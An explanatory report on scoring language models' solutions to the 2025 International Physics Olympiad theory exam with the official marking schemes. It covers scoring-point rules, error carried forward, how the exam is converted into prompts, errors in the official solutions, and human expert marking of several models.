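# Scoring language-model solutions to International Physics Olympiad problems with official marking schemes

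## The IPhO theory exam and its marking scheme

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is a yearly physics competition for secondary-school students. Countries normally send a team of five, but each student competes alone, in a written theory exam and a laboratory exam. Afterwards the organisers publish the problems with model solutions and marking schemes, which list what earns marks in each part of a solution, and how many. Since 2024 researchers and companies have given the theory problems to language models and used the same schemes to mark their solutions. Many of them report scores at gold-medal level. How much such a score means depends on how the marking works, and the organisers designed the marking for students' handwritten solutions.

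### Two exams, one medal

Under the *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads*, the theory exam consists of three problems, lasts five hours and carries 30 marks. The experimental exam also lasts five hours, takes place at least a full day later, and carries 20 marks for one or two problems. Contestants may bring only drawing instruments and a simple calculator. The host country writes the problems, which should need only standard school mathematics and no heavy numerical work. The organisers aim for about half the students to get over half the marks.

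France hosted the IPhO in July 2025. *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (Chandler, 2025) describes the theory exam, in which students calculated the distribution of mass in the Milky Way, modeled a clock that runs on changes in atmospheric pressure, and studied the bubbles in champagne. In the experimental exam, they dropped steel balls into sand and built balances to measure the Earth's magnetic field.

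A theory problem describes a physical situation and guides contestants through it in parts A, B, C and so on. Each part contains several sub-questions, with labels like B.2 and a stated number of marks. The 2025 exam had 40 sub-questions, worth between 0.2 and 2 marks each. Later sub-questions often need the results of earlier ones. Contestants may also have to read or draw figures. For sub-question C.4 of the galaxy problem, they had to read three peaks off a radio spectrum to find the velocities and distances of three sources, and some answers in the clock problem are drawings.

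Medals depend on the total out of 50. After a first round of marking, the organisers work out the minimum scores that would give gold to 8% of contestants, gold or silver to 25%, and a medal to half. The International Board, which consists of the leaders of all the national delegations, then votes on these minima. The organisers calculate them before the leaders dispute the marks on individual papers, so students who gain marks in the dispute can pass minima that are already fixed, and a few extra people may win medals. That is probably what happened in France in 2025. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tests a language-model system on that year's theory problems, reports 406 contestants and 37 gold medals, where 8% would have meant 33.

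IPhO medals depend on both the theory and experimental exams. Language models cannot handle experimental equipment such as sand and balances, and Qiu and colleagues left out the experimental exam partly for lack of instruments. Anyone who claims gold for a model therefore has to decide first what theory score should count as gold.

### How people mark the papers

The host country's markers grade every script using a marking scheme that the Board discusses together with the problems and must approve by majority vote. After the vote, the markers meet to settle the final and most detailed version. Three Board members attend this meeting, and their advice is binding.

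Delegation leaders also mark their own students' scripts, and have at least 12 hours to do so after receiving copies. They then compare marks with the organisers' markers, in a step that IPhO calls moderation. The organisers prefer to send the people who marked those scripts, and the markers need enough English for a quick discussion. If the two sides cannot agree, the Board decides. Agreed marks are final unless the three Board members consent to a change. This rule is meant to stop leaders from haggling over who gets the highest score.

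At least two people who know the physics read each script, and one of them, the student's own leader, has every reason to look for missed marks. The leader will challenge a marker who was too harsh but probably not one who was too generous, so moderation seems better at correcting harshness than generosity. This matters when a research team compares a model's marks with the students'.

The organisers can also override the marking scheme. Chandler reports that Brian Zhang, an American contestant, left the first question of the 2025 theory exam unanswered because he had spotted an error in it, and that the organisers gave him full credit.

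The detailed schemes follow a general rule that markers add marks for each correct intermediate or final result instead of starting from the maximum and subtracting for errors. A false remark between two correct equations therefore loses marks only if it invalidates an item listed in the scheme.

### Five lines for half a mark

The galaxy problem, IPhO's *Hydrogen and galaxies*, has a short sub-question that shows how such a list works. C.1 is worth 0.5 marks. It concerns a point mass, say a star, that sits a little above or below the flat disc of a galaxy, and it supplies the gravitational potential (the potential energy per unit mass):

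φ(r, z) = φ₀ ln(r/r₀) exp[−(z/z₀)²]

Here r is the distance from the galaxy's axis, z is the height above the central plane, and φ₀, r₀ and z₀ are constants. Contestants must find the equation for the vertical motion at fixed r, then show that the plane is a stable equilibrium when r is less than r₀ by giving the angular frequency ω₀ of small oscillations around it.

The scheme has five scoring points, as this report will call the separate lines of a marking scheme, and each is worth 0.1.

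Item C.1.1 awards the mark for using Newton's second law "or equivalent method". The force on the star is minus its mass times the gradient of the potential φ, but a contestant who starts from energy can also earn the mark.

C.1.2 is for projecting that law on the z axis. The mass cancels, which leaves d²z/dt² = −∂φ/∂z.

C.1.3 is for the equation of motion. Differentiating the potential gives d²z/dt² = (2φ₀/z₀²) ln(r/r₀) z exp[−(z/z₀)²].

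C.1.4 is for the same equation near the plane. When z is small, the exponential is close to 1 and the equation becomes d²z/dt² ≈ (2φ₀/z₀²) ln(r/r₀) z.

C.1.5 is for the frequency. If r < r₀, the logarithm is negative, so the acceleration always points back towards the plane, as it does for a mass on a spring. The frequency is then ω₀ = √[(2φ₀/z₀²) |ln(r/r₀)|].

Two of these lines, C.1.3 and C.1.5, reward results that the question asks for, and the other three reward intermediate steps. In answer-level scoring, a marker checks only the final expression and gives 0.5 or 0. In step-level scoring, the marker reads the written solution and decides on each of the five lines. Both methods give the same score for a complete and correct solution, but ω₀ with no working gets 0.5 from answer-level scoring and 0.1 from a literal reading of the scheme.

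The list also has no line for stating that the sign of the logarithm makes the plane stable, even though the question asks contestants to "show that" it is stable. A contestant who writes the correct ω₀ with its absolute-value bars, but never explains the bars, can still earn all five marks. Even the lines that reward steps are mostly for writing a particular equation, and the reasoning that links one equation to the next earns marks only to the extent that it shows up in the next equation.

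The gap between the two kinds of score can be much wider than in C.1. Sub-question B.1 of the IPhO problem *Champagne!* asks how fast a hole opens in the thin liquid film on top of a bubble. The answer is v = √(2σ/ρh), where σ is the surface tension, ρ the density of the liquid and h the thickness of the film. This is a known result in fluid mechanics, the Taylor–Culick speed, and a well-read contestant or a language model could write it down without deriving it. An answer-level check would then give all 1.1 marks. Under the official scheme, the exact expression earns 0.2, and the other 0.9 is for the kinetic energy, the surface energy and the balance between them. A contestant who gets the formula from dimensional analysis alone, without the factor 2, receives 0.2 for the whole sub-question.

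Other lines require less judgement, or a different kind. Many numerical answers are accepted within a range. The viscosity of champagne in sub-question A.4, for example, may be anything from 1 to 4 thousandths of a pascal-second, because contestants have to estimate it from a photograph. In the clock problem, *Cox's Timepiece*, some lines are all or nothing, and others give half their value for a correct formula with a wrong number. Sub-question C.3 of that problem carries 2 marks, and 1.5 of them depend on two sketched graphs. One line gives credit for showing an instantaneous switch, and another for showing that the first step lasts longer than the rest. To score a model on those lines, a marker needs a drawing or an acceptable substitute.

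### Error carried forward

Sub-questions build on each other, so one early mistake could lose a contestant the marks for a whole problem. Under the convention of error carried forward, later work that is consistent with an earlier mistake can still earn marks. The IPhO's general rules award full marks for every later result if the contestant makes no further errors, unless the mistake clearly made the later work easier, in which case the marker reduces the marks accordingly.

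If a contestant in C.1 forgets the factor 2 when differentiating the exponential but does everything else correctly, the equation of motion and the two expressions that follow from it will all be wrong. The missing 2 doesn't make the problem easier, so a marker who applies the rule deducts 0.1 points instead of the 0.3 that a marker who ignores it would deduct.

| Scoring point | Full marks | Factor 2 missing, error carried forward | Factor 2 missing, no carrying forward |
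|---|---|---|---|
| C.1.1 Newton's second law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C.1.2 Projection on the z axis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C.1.3 Equation of motion | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C.1.4 Equation near the plane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C.1.5 Expression for ω₀ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An answer-level check gives this solution nothing.

The scheme for C.1 does not mention carrying errors forward, so a marker has to know the general rule. The champagne scheme spells it out in several places. Its last sub-question, C.3, asks how high the cork flies from a bottle at 6 °C, and the official answer is 7.7 metres. The gas loses pressure as it pushes the cork out. A contestant who treats the pressure as constant overestimates the work it does (3 joules, where the correct figure is a little under 2.6) and ends up with 12 metres. By the instructions in IPhO's scheme this contestant loses the 0.3 marks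 for the work, and presumably another 0.1 for not using the law of adiabatic expansion, but can collect every other line, including the 0.2 for the final height. That makes 1.0 out of 1.3 for an answer that is off by more than half. (The eight printed lines actually add up to 1.4, a slip in the scheme.)

The organisers are even more lenient in sub-question A.6 of the same problem, which asks for the characteristic time over which the champagne loses its dissolved gas. A contestant gets full marks for that line of the marking scheme even if the numerical coefficient is wrong or missing.

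The general rules are not fully consistent. Contestants should also consider whether a result makes physical sense. If an error has carried forward and the contestant remarks that the unit or order of magnitude must be wrong, but cannot correct it, the marker should give at most two thirds of the marks. Under a literal reading, a student who points out the problem may score lower than one who says nothing. Human markers and leaders can resolve such a case by discussing it. A research team with only the published scheme has to choose an interpretation, and teams may well choose different ones.

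### Two hundred small decisions

Qiu and colleagues counted 205 scoring points in the 2025 theory exam, with 83 in the galaxy problem, 57 in the clock problem and 65 in the champagne problem. The exam is out of 30 marks, so each scoring point is worth about 0.15 marks on average. The average is 0.12 marks in the galaxy problem and nearly 0.18 in the clock problem, though the final part of the clock problem alone has 38 scoring points.

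They also write the arithmetic as a formula. If scoring point j in part i is worth Sᵢⱼ marks, the score for the part is

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ × (1 if the solution addresses the point, 0 if it does not)

and the score for the problem is the sum over its parts. This is slightly simpler than the official practice, since it has no place for the lines on which a contestant can get half. "Addresses" is also doing a lot of work. Someone has to decide whether a solution that jumps straight to the equation of motion in C.1 has addressed Newton's second law and the projection as well, or has skipped them. Each such decision moves the score by very little, but a marker makes about two hundred of them per solution, and one who leans the same way on ten of the 0.1 lines has shifted the total by a whole mark.

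### Why people who test language models wanted this

Most earlier physics tests for language models had no such marking scheme. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recent olympiad exams, compares twelve of these tests, ten of which grade only the final answer. OlympiadBench (He and colleagues, 2024) is typical. It contains IPhO problems up to 2021 and reports the percentage of a model's final answers that match the official ones. This method is appealing because a program can do most of the comparison and the result is hard to dispute. But it gives no credit for a nearly complete solution with a slip in the last line, and full credit for a right answer reached through bad reasoning.

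The two exceptions check steps, but not those in an official marking scheme. OlympicArena (2024) uses steps written by GPT-4, and PhysReason (2025) looks for the first wrong step in the model's solution. An IPhO scheme provides a list that physicists wrote and the delegation leaders approved before any language model had seen the problem. It also gives the model a mark out of 30, which, as Yu and colleagues point out, can be compared with contestants' exam scores, unlike a percentage of matching answers.

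Qiu and colleagues had other reasons for choosing the 2025 exam. The problems were new in July of that year, which reduced the risk of contamination (questions or solutions already being in a model's training data). Several of the physical situations rarely or never appear in earlier olympiads, and some sub-questions require careful measurement from a figure. These reasons for using a new IPhO exam would apply even if graders checked only the final answers. The marking scheme is useful because it also gives credit for the steps leading to an answer.

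Whether a reported score reflects the route to the answer depends on what earned the marks and who awarded them, details that headlines about gold medals tend to leave out. Marks may be given for the final results, the steps on the official list, or some mixture of the two, with or without errors carried forward. In France, the organisers' markers awarded the marks, the students' own leaders checked the scripts, and a Board settled disputes. No leader argues for a model's solution and no Board hears appeals, and the marker may be a former olympiad medallist, an employee of the company that built the model, or another language model.

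## Preparing the exam and checking the official solutions

The organisers publish the IPhO exam as PDF files designed for students working on paper. In 2025 the theory problems averaged about five pages and five figures each, and every problem had a separate answer sheet. Before marking a model's solutions, researchers have to convert this material into model input, decide how to handle tasks that need a drawing, and deal with any mistakes in the official solutions. Some of these choices make little difference, but others can change a score by several marks out of 30.

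### From PDF to prompt

Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, advises against giving the model the PDF itself, though this is the easiest method, because automatic text recognition often makes errors and the model then solves a slightly different problem. Yu and colleagues do use text recognition. Their software converts the PDFs into plain text with the formulas in LaTeX and matches each question to its official answer by number. Human experts then read every pair and correct recognition errors and mismatches. The team also rewrites each line of the marking scheme in a standard form that a grading model can apply.

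They then copy the relevant background from earlier in the problem into a separate context field, so that the model can answer each question on its own. They split compound questions into numbered tasks, so "Find the speed and acceleration" becomes "(1) Find the speed. (2) Find the acceleration". They also name the required unit.

Yu and colleagues say that naming the unit leaves the difficulty unchanged, which seems about right for IPhO questions. Some of these already name the unit, such as sub-question B.2 of the galaxy problem, which asks for a mass in solar masses. The edit mainly helps the grading software, which compares numbers that the model has to write without units. Numbering the tasks probably helps the model more. Sub-question B.3 of the galaxy problem is worth 1.8 marks and asks for a velocity formula with two constants, its form in two limiting cases, a simplified formula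 for the mass and an estimate of the mass of a real galaxy. A student can easily forget one of these, and Yu and colleagues number the tasks partly to reduce such omissions. The context field is harder to judge, because finding the relevant background in a five-page problem is part of solving it, and whoever fills in the field does that for the model.

Huang converted the 2025 exam by hand and tried to avoid adding hints. Most of the effort went into the figures. Huang tested Google's Gemini models, which use a fixed number of tokens (the units of input a model processes) for each image, about 2,240 at the highest resolution, however much of the image is blank. Huang therefore cropped away empty background and split two-panel figures into separate images, which doubles the tokens available for the same content. In the galaxy problem, this separates a photograph of a galaxy from a graph of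 its rotation speeds. The split adds no hint, since the questions already refer to the two panels as Fig. 1(A) and Fig. 1(B). Cropping and splitting mostly restore detail that the model would otherwise lose and that a student can see on a sharp printout and measure with a ruler.

The answer sheets also need checking, because they can contain material required to answer a question. Sub-question A.2 of the clock problem tells contestants to complete a table that appears only on the answer sheet, so a model can't answer it without being given the table. Huang added the table to the question with a one-line label, but left out answer-sheet material wherever the question was complete without it.

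Huang did not test how much any of these edits affects the score, but estimates that leaving one out would lower it slightly at most, and that detecting the difference would take many more hand-marked solutions. That may well hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strong model tested, but a weaker model could depend on the edits more. Huang's version of the exam and Yu and colleagues' dataset are both public, so later teams can reuse either, and two scores "on IPhO 2025" may come from differently worded questions.

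### Tasks that need a drawing

Most of the models in these tests return only text. Yu and colleagues remove the tasks that require a diagram, which leaves 29.4 of the 30 theory marks for 2025 and 29.3 for 2024. The 0.6 marks missing from 2025 match the value of sub-question C.5 of the galaxy problem, in which contestants mark three radio sources on a map of the Milky Way. If the team removed C.5, they also removed 0.1 marks that IPhO's scheme gives for a conclusion in words. The remaining 29.4 marks must still include some for drawing, because the clock problem's two sketched graphs alone are worth more than 0.6.

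Removing marks also makes percentages ambiguous. The best model in Yu and colleagues' test scored 22.7 marks, which is 77.2% of the remaining 29.4 but 75.7% of the original 30. Huang's comparison of published results uses 75.7%.

Huang keeps the drawing tasks. The model has to describe in mathematically precise words how to draw the figure, and a human marker awards the points if a student could reconstruct it without ambiguity. This keeps all 30 marks available but changes the task. In C.5, a contestant earns 0.1 for drawing the line of sight at the correct angle, and the official solution explains how to construct it from the printed grid without a protractor. A model can write that the line leaves the Sun at 30° to the direction of the galactic centre, which is the angle given in the question. The three circles that follow are just as easy to describe, since their radii are the answers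 to C.4. For this sub-question, describing the figure is probably easier than drawing it. Describing the clock graphs saves less work because their shape is more complicated.

### Three errors in the official material

In February 2026 the official website of the 2025 olympiad still had no solutions or marking schemes, so Huang took them from an unofficial archive, as Qiu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had done. Huang then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the questions and solutions, checked the flagged issues by hand, and found three errors. Huang found no public mention of them, although several teams had already marked models' answers to this exam. Two of the errors are in the first problem, so Brian Zhang, the contestant who left the first question blank, may have noticed one of them during the exam.

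One is in the graph for sub-question B.2 of the galaxy problem. Contestants have to find the mass of a galaxy's central bulge from a red curve, which shows how fast objects would orbit at each distance r if all the galaxy's mass were in the bulge. In any spherical galaxy, the orbital speed v depends only on the mass M(r) inside the orbit:

v(r)² = G M(r)/r, so M(r) = r v(r)²/G

where G is the gravitational constant. Outside the bulge M(r) should stay constant, which means that v falls as 1/√r. The printed curve falls faster. By the formula above, the enclosed mass then shrinks as the orbit gets larger, and this would require negative mass in between.

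A contestant can read any point outside the bulge, and with this curve the mass they calculate depends on which point they choose. IPhO's solution takes 20 km/s at 10 kiloparsecs and gets about 900 million solar masses, with a tolerance of 25%. On a correct curve through that point, the speed at a quarter of the distance would be 40 km/s. The printed curve must be higher there, and a contestant who correctly read anything above about 44 km/s would fall outside the tolerance. Huang kept the graph but changed the marking to accept any point to the right of the peak, as long as the mass is within 25% of the value that an exact reading of that point would give. A fair grader should do the same. The mass is worth 0.1 marks, and a strict marker could also withhold 0.1 for the reading.

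A model may already have lost marks because of this. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests based on thirteen science olympiads, reports that medallists gave OpenAI's GPT-5 0.3 out of 0.5 for B.2 because its physics was right but it had used "the wrong point on the correct curve". The paper presents this as a failure to read graphs. If the point was to the right of the peak and GPT-5 read it accurately, Huang's corrected scheme would give it full marks.

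The error in sub-question C.4 is a wrong sign. A radio telescope points 30° away from the galactic centre and picks up hydrogen at three frequencies close to f₀ = 1,420 MHz. Contestants convert each frequency shift into a velocity along the line of sight, v_r, and then into a distance R from the centre. The formula from the previous sub-question is

v_r = v☉ (R☉/R − 1) sin 30°

with v☉ = 220 km/s for the Sun's speed and R☉ for its distance from the centre. The accompanying diagram shows a source closer to the centre than the Sun. For such a source R☉/R is greater than 1 and v_r is positive, so the source is moving away and its frequency should drop. The graph shows the opposite, with all three peaks at positive values of f − f₀. IPhO's solution uses a Doppler formula that also has the wrong sign, and the two mistakes cancel. It arrives at distances of 0.95, 0.78 and 0.67 R☉.

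A contestant who reads the axis as printed and uses the correct Doppler formula gets negative velocities. The resulting distances are about 1.06, 1.40 and 2.0 R☉, which puts all three sources outside the Sun's orbit. This answer is consistent with the graph but wrong under the official scheme, and the contestant could lose 0.4 of the 0.6 marks, for the formula, the velocities and the distances. Contestants have to plot these distances on the map in C.5, so they could lose another 0.4 there if the marker did not carry the difference forward.

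Huang relabelled the axis as f₀ − f and added the missing minus sign to the scheme. Of the three corrections, only this one changes the model's input, so Huang's model was tested on a slightly different exam from the one given to the students and earlier models. A grader who keeps the original graph should accept both sets of distances.

The third error, in sub-question B.3 of the champagne problem, is only in the solution. Contestants work out the thickness h of the liquid film on a bubble of radius a from the time t_b that the film takes to burst. IPhO's solution starts correctly with h = 2σ/(ρv²), where σ is the surface tension, ρ the density of the liquid and v the speed at which the hole opens. That speed is r_c/t_b, and the problem gives the final radius of the hole as r_c = (2/√3) a² √(ρg/σ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Substituting these gives

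h = 3σ² t_b² / (2a⁴ρ²g)

but the solution prints

h = (3t_b²/2a⁴) √(σ³/(ρ³g))

The printed version cannot be right, because its units cancel and leave a pure number instead of a length. With the problem's data it gives about 0.0018, which in metres would make the film more than three times as thick as the bubble's radius. The official numerical answer, 3.7 micrometres, is still right, because the organisers evidently calculated it from the first formula.

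Only 0.1 marks depend on the expression for h, and the scheme also accepts h in terms of v, which the official solution gives correctly. But a human or machine grader could mark a model's correct, fully substituted formula wrong because it differs from the printed one. Huang left the scheme unchanged and used the correct formula when marking.

The scheme awards 0.2 for the numerical value and lists only 3.7 micrometres, but it accepts any bubble radius between 0.5 and 0.6 millimetres. Since h depends on the fourth power of the radius, that range corresponds to thicknesses from about 4.9 down to 2.3 micrometres. A grader who carries the radius forward should accept any thickness in that range. Huang does not discuss this discrepancy.

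Huang aimed for a dataset without any errors, but the lines for sub-question C.3 of the champagne problem still add up to 0.1 too much, so a program that sums them can give a model 10.1 out of 10. The choice of reviewer may also have affected which errors were found, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the solutions and was then tested on the exam. A model is more likely to flag an official answer that contradicts its own than one that contains the same mistake, so its review will tend to find the errors that would have lost it marks. Huang's corrections are still sound physics, and they affect at most about one mark.

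### The whole problem or one sub-question at a time

How a team presents the questions can matter much more. In one-shot solving, the model receives a complete problem and writes one long solution. In interleaved solving, it receives and answers one sub-question at a time, with the earlier sub-questions and its own answers kept in its context.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with four models on four exams: IPhO 2025, its chemistry counterpart, and the Chinese national olympiads in physics and chemistry. A judge model awarded the marks. Interleaved solving scored higher in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in chemistry (33.98 against 33.52 out of 60). On IPhO 2025 it added between 2.8 and 4.8 marks. The last column below shows the same models' interleaved scores on IPhO 2025 in the study's main evaluation.

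| Model | One-shot | Interleaved | Interleaved, main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 | 25.67 | 26.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 | 27.30 | 29.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 | 25.63 | 22.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 | 22.73 | 22.29 |

Interleaved solving seems to raise IPhO scores, since every interleaved score in the table is above the same model's one-shot score. The size of the gain is much less certain. GPT-5.5 gained 4.8 marks in the direct comparison, but its score in the main evaluation is only 1.3 above the one-shot result. On the Chinese physics exam, its interleaved score in the main evaluation, 270.3 out of 320, is lower than its one-shot score of 285.6. The choice of method can still decide whether a model reaches 23.4, the theory score that Zhao and colleagues treat as equivalent to a gold medal. In the direct comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 pass this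 threshold only with interleaved solving.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the model can focus on one sub-question at a time. It also gets more chances to produce a usable answer. If a reply is empty or incomplete, for instance because the model reached its reasoning-token limit, their program repeats the request up to five times and keeps the first valid reply.

The drawback is that a wrong answer stays in the model's context and can mislead it later. Huang expects this to make scores vary more from run to run. For example, in 5 of 20 attempts at sub-question C.2 of the clock problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a force the wrong sign, so that it pulled a mass back to the centre instead of pushing it away. The next sub-question, worth 2 marks, starts from that force. Huang's agent (a program that runs the model several times and combines its answers) compared attempts and fixed the sign before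 moving on, whereas a single interleaved run would have carried the error forward.

Interleaved solving resembles how a contestant works, and Huang considers it the closest match, but a contestant has the whole problem from the start and can read ahead and go back. Sub-question C.1 of the champagne problem asks for the gas pressure in a bottle at two temperatures. The official answers are 4.81 and 7.76 bar, and just below the question the problem gives slightly different values, 4.69 and 7.45 bar, for use in later parts. A student whose answer is ten times too large can use these values to notice and correct the error, as can a model that receives the whole problem. An interleaved model receives them only after it has answered C.1.

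Yu and colleagues give every model the same prepared context for each question. A model therefore cannot carry over its own earlier mistakes, but it may have to derive earlier results again.

### Images, descriptions or no figures at all

A team also has to decide how the model receives the figures. Yu and colleagues found that scores fall as figures become more important to a question. Across thirteen exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86% on questions without figures, 81% where the figure only illustrates the text, 75% where it defines variables, and 67% where the model has to read data from it. Each group contains different questions, though, so those with data figures may be harder for other reasons.

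Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled test. Twelve models that can read images answered the same 12 sub-questions four times under each of three conditions. The average score was 72.75% with the original image, 71.73% with a checked description of it in words, and 49.85% with no visual information. Removing the visual information therefore lowered scores greatly on questions that depend on figures, while the one-point gap between images and descriptions is well within the margin of error.

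These averages mix three sciences, with four sub-questions each from physics, chemistry and biology olympiads, and the sciences behave differently.

| | Image | Description | No visual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 78.82% | 81.57% | 55.47% |
| Chemistry | 53.72% | 48.70% | 17.73% |
| Biology | 85.79% | 84.99% | 76.50% |

Images clearly beat descriptions only in chemistry, where the exact structure of a molecule matters. In physics, descriptions scored slightly higher, but with four sub-questions this could easily be chance. The physics score without any figure is surprisingly high, which may be because some marks don't depend on the figure. In B.2 of the galaxy problem, for example, 0.3 of the 0.5 marks are for formulas that a contestant can write down without the graph.

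A figure description can also spare the model part of the task. In C.4 of the galaxy problem, contestants earn 0.2 marks for reading the three frequency shifts off the graph, and a model given a description that lists them doesn't have to read the graph. Whoever writes the descriptions should at least not know the answers. Under Zhao and colleagues' general instructions for converting exams, the converting model receives the official solution and marking scheme with the question, and is told to describe the necessary figures for solvers that cannot see them. It could easily mention the exact point on a curve that the official solution uses, although medallists then check the text. For the 2026 exams, the team tightened the procedure so that the model writing the descriptions sees only the question pages. The IPhO 2025 scores in their main evaluation come from text-only input, apparently prepared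 under the older instructions.

Models that do receive images may need help with measuring. Qiu and colleagues gave their agent a separate tool that measures figures. Huang's agent can write a short program to locate points on a figure, and it takes the median of three measurements. Such help seems fair, since contestants may bring drawing instruments. More precise tools do not always improve the score, though. The peaks in C.4 lie exactly on grid lines, and IPhO's scheme allows an error of only 0.01 km/s in the velocities. Huang notes that a program can introduce an error of about 1% where the model would otherwise read the grid value. For the middle peak, that would shift the velocity by 0.3 km/s, thirty times the tolerance. Huang therefore lets the model decide for each figure whether to measure with a program or read the value directly.

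## Marking by human experts

Marking one attempt at the exam means deciding on about 200 scoring points. In three studies of IPhO 2025, people made these decisions. Qiu and colleagues used a group of experts that included past olympiad medallists, Huang marked alone, and Zhao and colleagues recruited two gold medallists who marked together. They all started from the official marking schemes, but these leave room for judgement, and the markers exercised that judgement in different ways.

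### The markers and the solvers

Qiu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, both alone and inside an agent called Physics Supernova. In the agent, the model plans its own work and decides when to call its tools. One tool measures figures, and another reviews draft solutions by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro again with instructions to act as an "uncompromising" peer reviewer. The instructions also state that the solution contains an error, whether or not it does.

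The team ran the model, the agent and two versions of the agent that each lacked one tool five times on each problem. For each solution, the experts added up the marks for the scoring points it addressed. In total they marked the equivalent of 20 full exams, or about 4,100 scoring points. The paper does not name the experts or give their number. One of its two lead authors, Jingzhe Shi, came tenth at IPhO 2021 and worked as a marker at IPhO 2022, so the team had some direct knowledge of official practice.

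Huang's agent uses a later and stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the clock problem, it writes four solutions to each sub-question and merges them in pairs, then merges the two results. At each merge, the model checks both versions for errors and writes a corrected one. For the other two problems, the agent starts from two solutions and adds the measuring step described above. Huang ran the agent five times with web search turned off and gave it 30 out of 30 every time. Huang acknowledges that the model's training data may include the questions, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven months after the exam. Huang is the paper's only author and mentions no other marker.

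Two medallists who had both ranked in the world's top ten marked answers from five models for Zhao and colleagues, and agreed on each score. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24.1 marks, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 21.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B got 15.2. The team wanted these scores mainly as a reference for calibrating a judge model.

### Where the models lost marks

Gemini 2.5 Pro alone averaged 21.4 marks in Qiu and colleagues' test, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs. The agent averaged 23.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The averages for each part show where marks were lost.

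| Part | Marks available | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Physics Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy A: hydrogen atom | 2.2 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Galaxy B: rotation of galaxies | 2.5 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| Galaxy C: mass of the Milky Way | 3.0 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Galaxy D: modified dynamics | 2.3 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| Clock A: submerged tube | 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Clock B: two-part tube | 2.0 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Clock C: the complete clock | 6.7 | 3.04 | 3.62 |
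| Champagne A: growth of bubbles | 4.3 | 3.70 | 4.02 |
| Champagne B: sound of bubbles | 3.3 | 2.74 | 3.26 |
| Champagne C: popping the cork | 2.4 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Total | 30 | 21.4 | 23.5 |

Part C of the clock problem is worth 22% of the marks, but it accounts for 43% of the marks the model lost and 47% of those the agent lost. Students also found the problem hard, and a total of about 5 out of 10 was enough to place in the top tenth. The results for Part C also varied most from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.02 for the model and 0.79 for the agent. In the last part of the champagne problem, both lost about half the marks, and the tools made no visible difference.

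The paper concludes that the agent's advantage over the model grows with the difficulty of the problem. The average gains do rise with difficulty, from 0.56 marks on the galaxy problem to 0.74 on champagne and 0.78 on the clock. But the clock scores vary so much that an average gain of 0.78 over five runs could easily be chance. The overall gain of 2.1 marks is much harder to explain by chance.

The improvement in Part C of the galaxy problem probably comes from better measurement. The three peaks in sub-question C.4 are at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. In five trial readings without the image tool, Gemini missed every peak by at least 0.01 MHz. With the tool, it read each of the outer peaks exactly in three of the five trials, but it always read the middle peak as 0.155 or 0.160 MHz. Even an error of 0.005 MHz changes the velocity by about 1 km/s, a hundred times the tolerance in IPhO's scheme.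 A marker could withhold the marks for the velocities, or carry the error forward and award them for correct work based on the wrong reading. The paper does not report what its experts did.

### A minus sign in the clock problem

Part C of the clock problem caused difficulties in all three studies. A cistern of mercury and a tube that dips into it hang from two cables, which run over pulleys to opposite sides of a sliding block. The tube is closed at the top, where it widens into a bulb. When atmospheric pressure rises, mercury moves from the cistern into the tube. This increases the tension in the tube's cable and reduces it in the cistern's, and the block slides if the difference overcomes friction.

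Sub-question C.1 asks how much friction would keep the block still forever. In C.2, something holds the block at a distance X from the centre, at normal pressure, and contestants have to find the total pull of the cables. The answer in IPhO's solution is

T ≈ 4S_b S_c ρgX/(S_b + S_c)

where S_b and S_c are the cross-sectional areas of the bulb and the cistern, ρ is the density of mercury and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pull is directed away from the centre. If the block moves towards the tube's side, the tube sinks and the cistern rises, so more mercury flows into the tube and drags the block further. C.3 then asks when the block stays at one end for good and when it jumps back and forth between the two ends every week. C.4 and C.5 build on the second case.

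Gemini 3.1 Pro got the sign of this force wrong in 5 of the 20 solutions that Huang's agent wrote before merging. In 5 of the 20 solutions for C.3, it had the correct force in its context but added a minus sign when copying it. Huang suspects that training has biased the model towards the sign for a spring, since most forces proportional to a displacement pull back towards the centre.

Huang writes that such an error "would be severely penalized", but on a literal reading of IPhO's scheme, it loses few marks in C.2 itself. If the sign goes wrong only in the last step, the solution loses the 0.2 marks for the force and keeps the other 0.8, which are for describing the mercury levels and applying the physical laws. The error matters more in C.3, because a block that the cables pull towards the centre would follow the pressure gradually instead of jumping from end to end. The scheme gives 0.2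 for the force, 0.3 for the conditions that separate the two cases, 0.2 for an instantaneous jump and 0.2 for a rectangular graph, so at least 0.9 of the 2 marks are at risk. To carry the error forward, a marker would have to work out what the graphs should look like for the wrong force.

These rates are rough, since each comes from 20 solutions, but they imply that the model would often fail on its own. If it gets the sign right three times out of four in C.2 and then again in C.3, only about 56% of single runs avoid both errors. Merging helps because Gemini always chose the correct sign when Huang gave it one correct and one incorrect solution. If the errors are independent, two solutions to the same sub-question will both be wrong one time in 16, and four will all be wrong one time in 256. An agent with two solutions per sub-question should then get both signs right about 88% of the time.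 Huang roughly estimates that such an agent would get a perfect score on the clock problem about 90% of the time.

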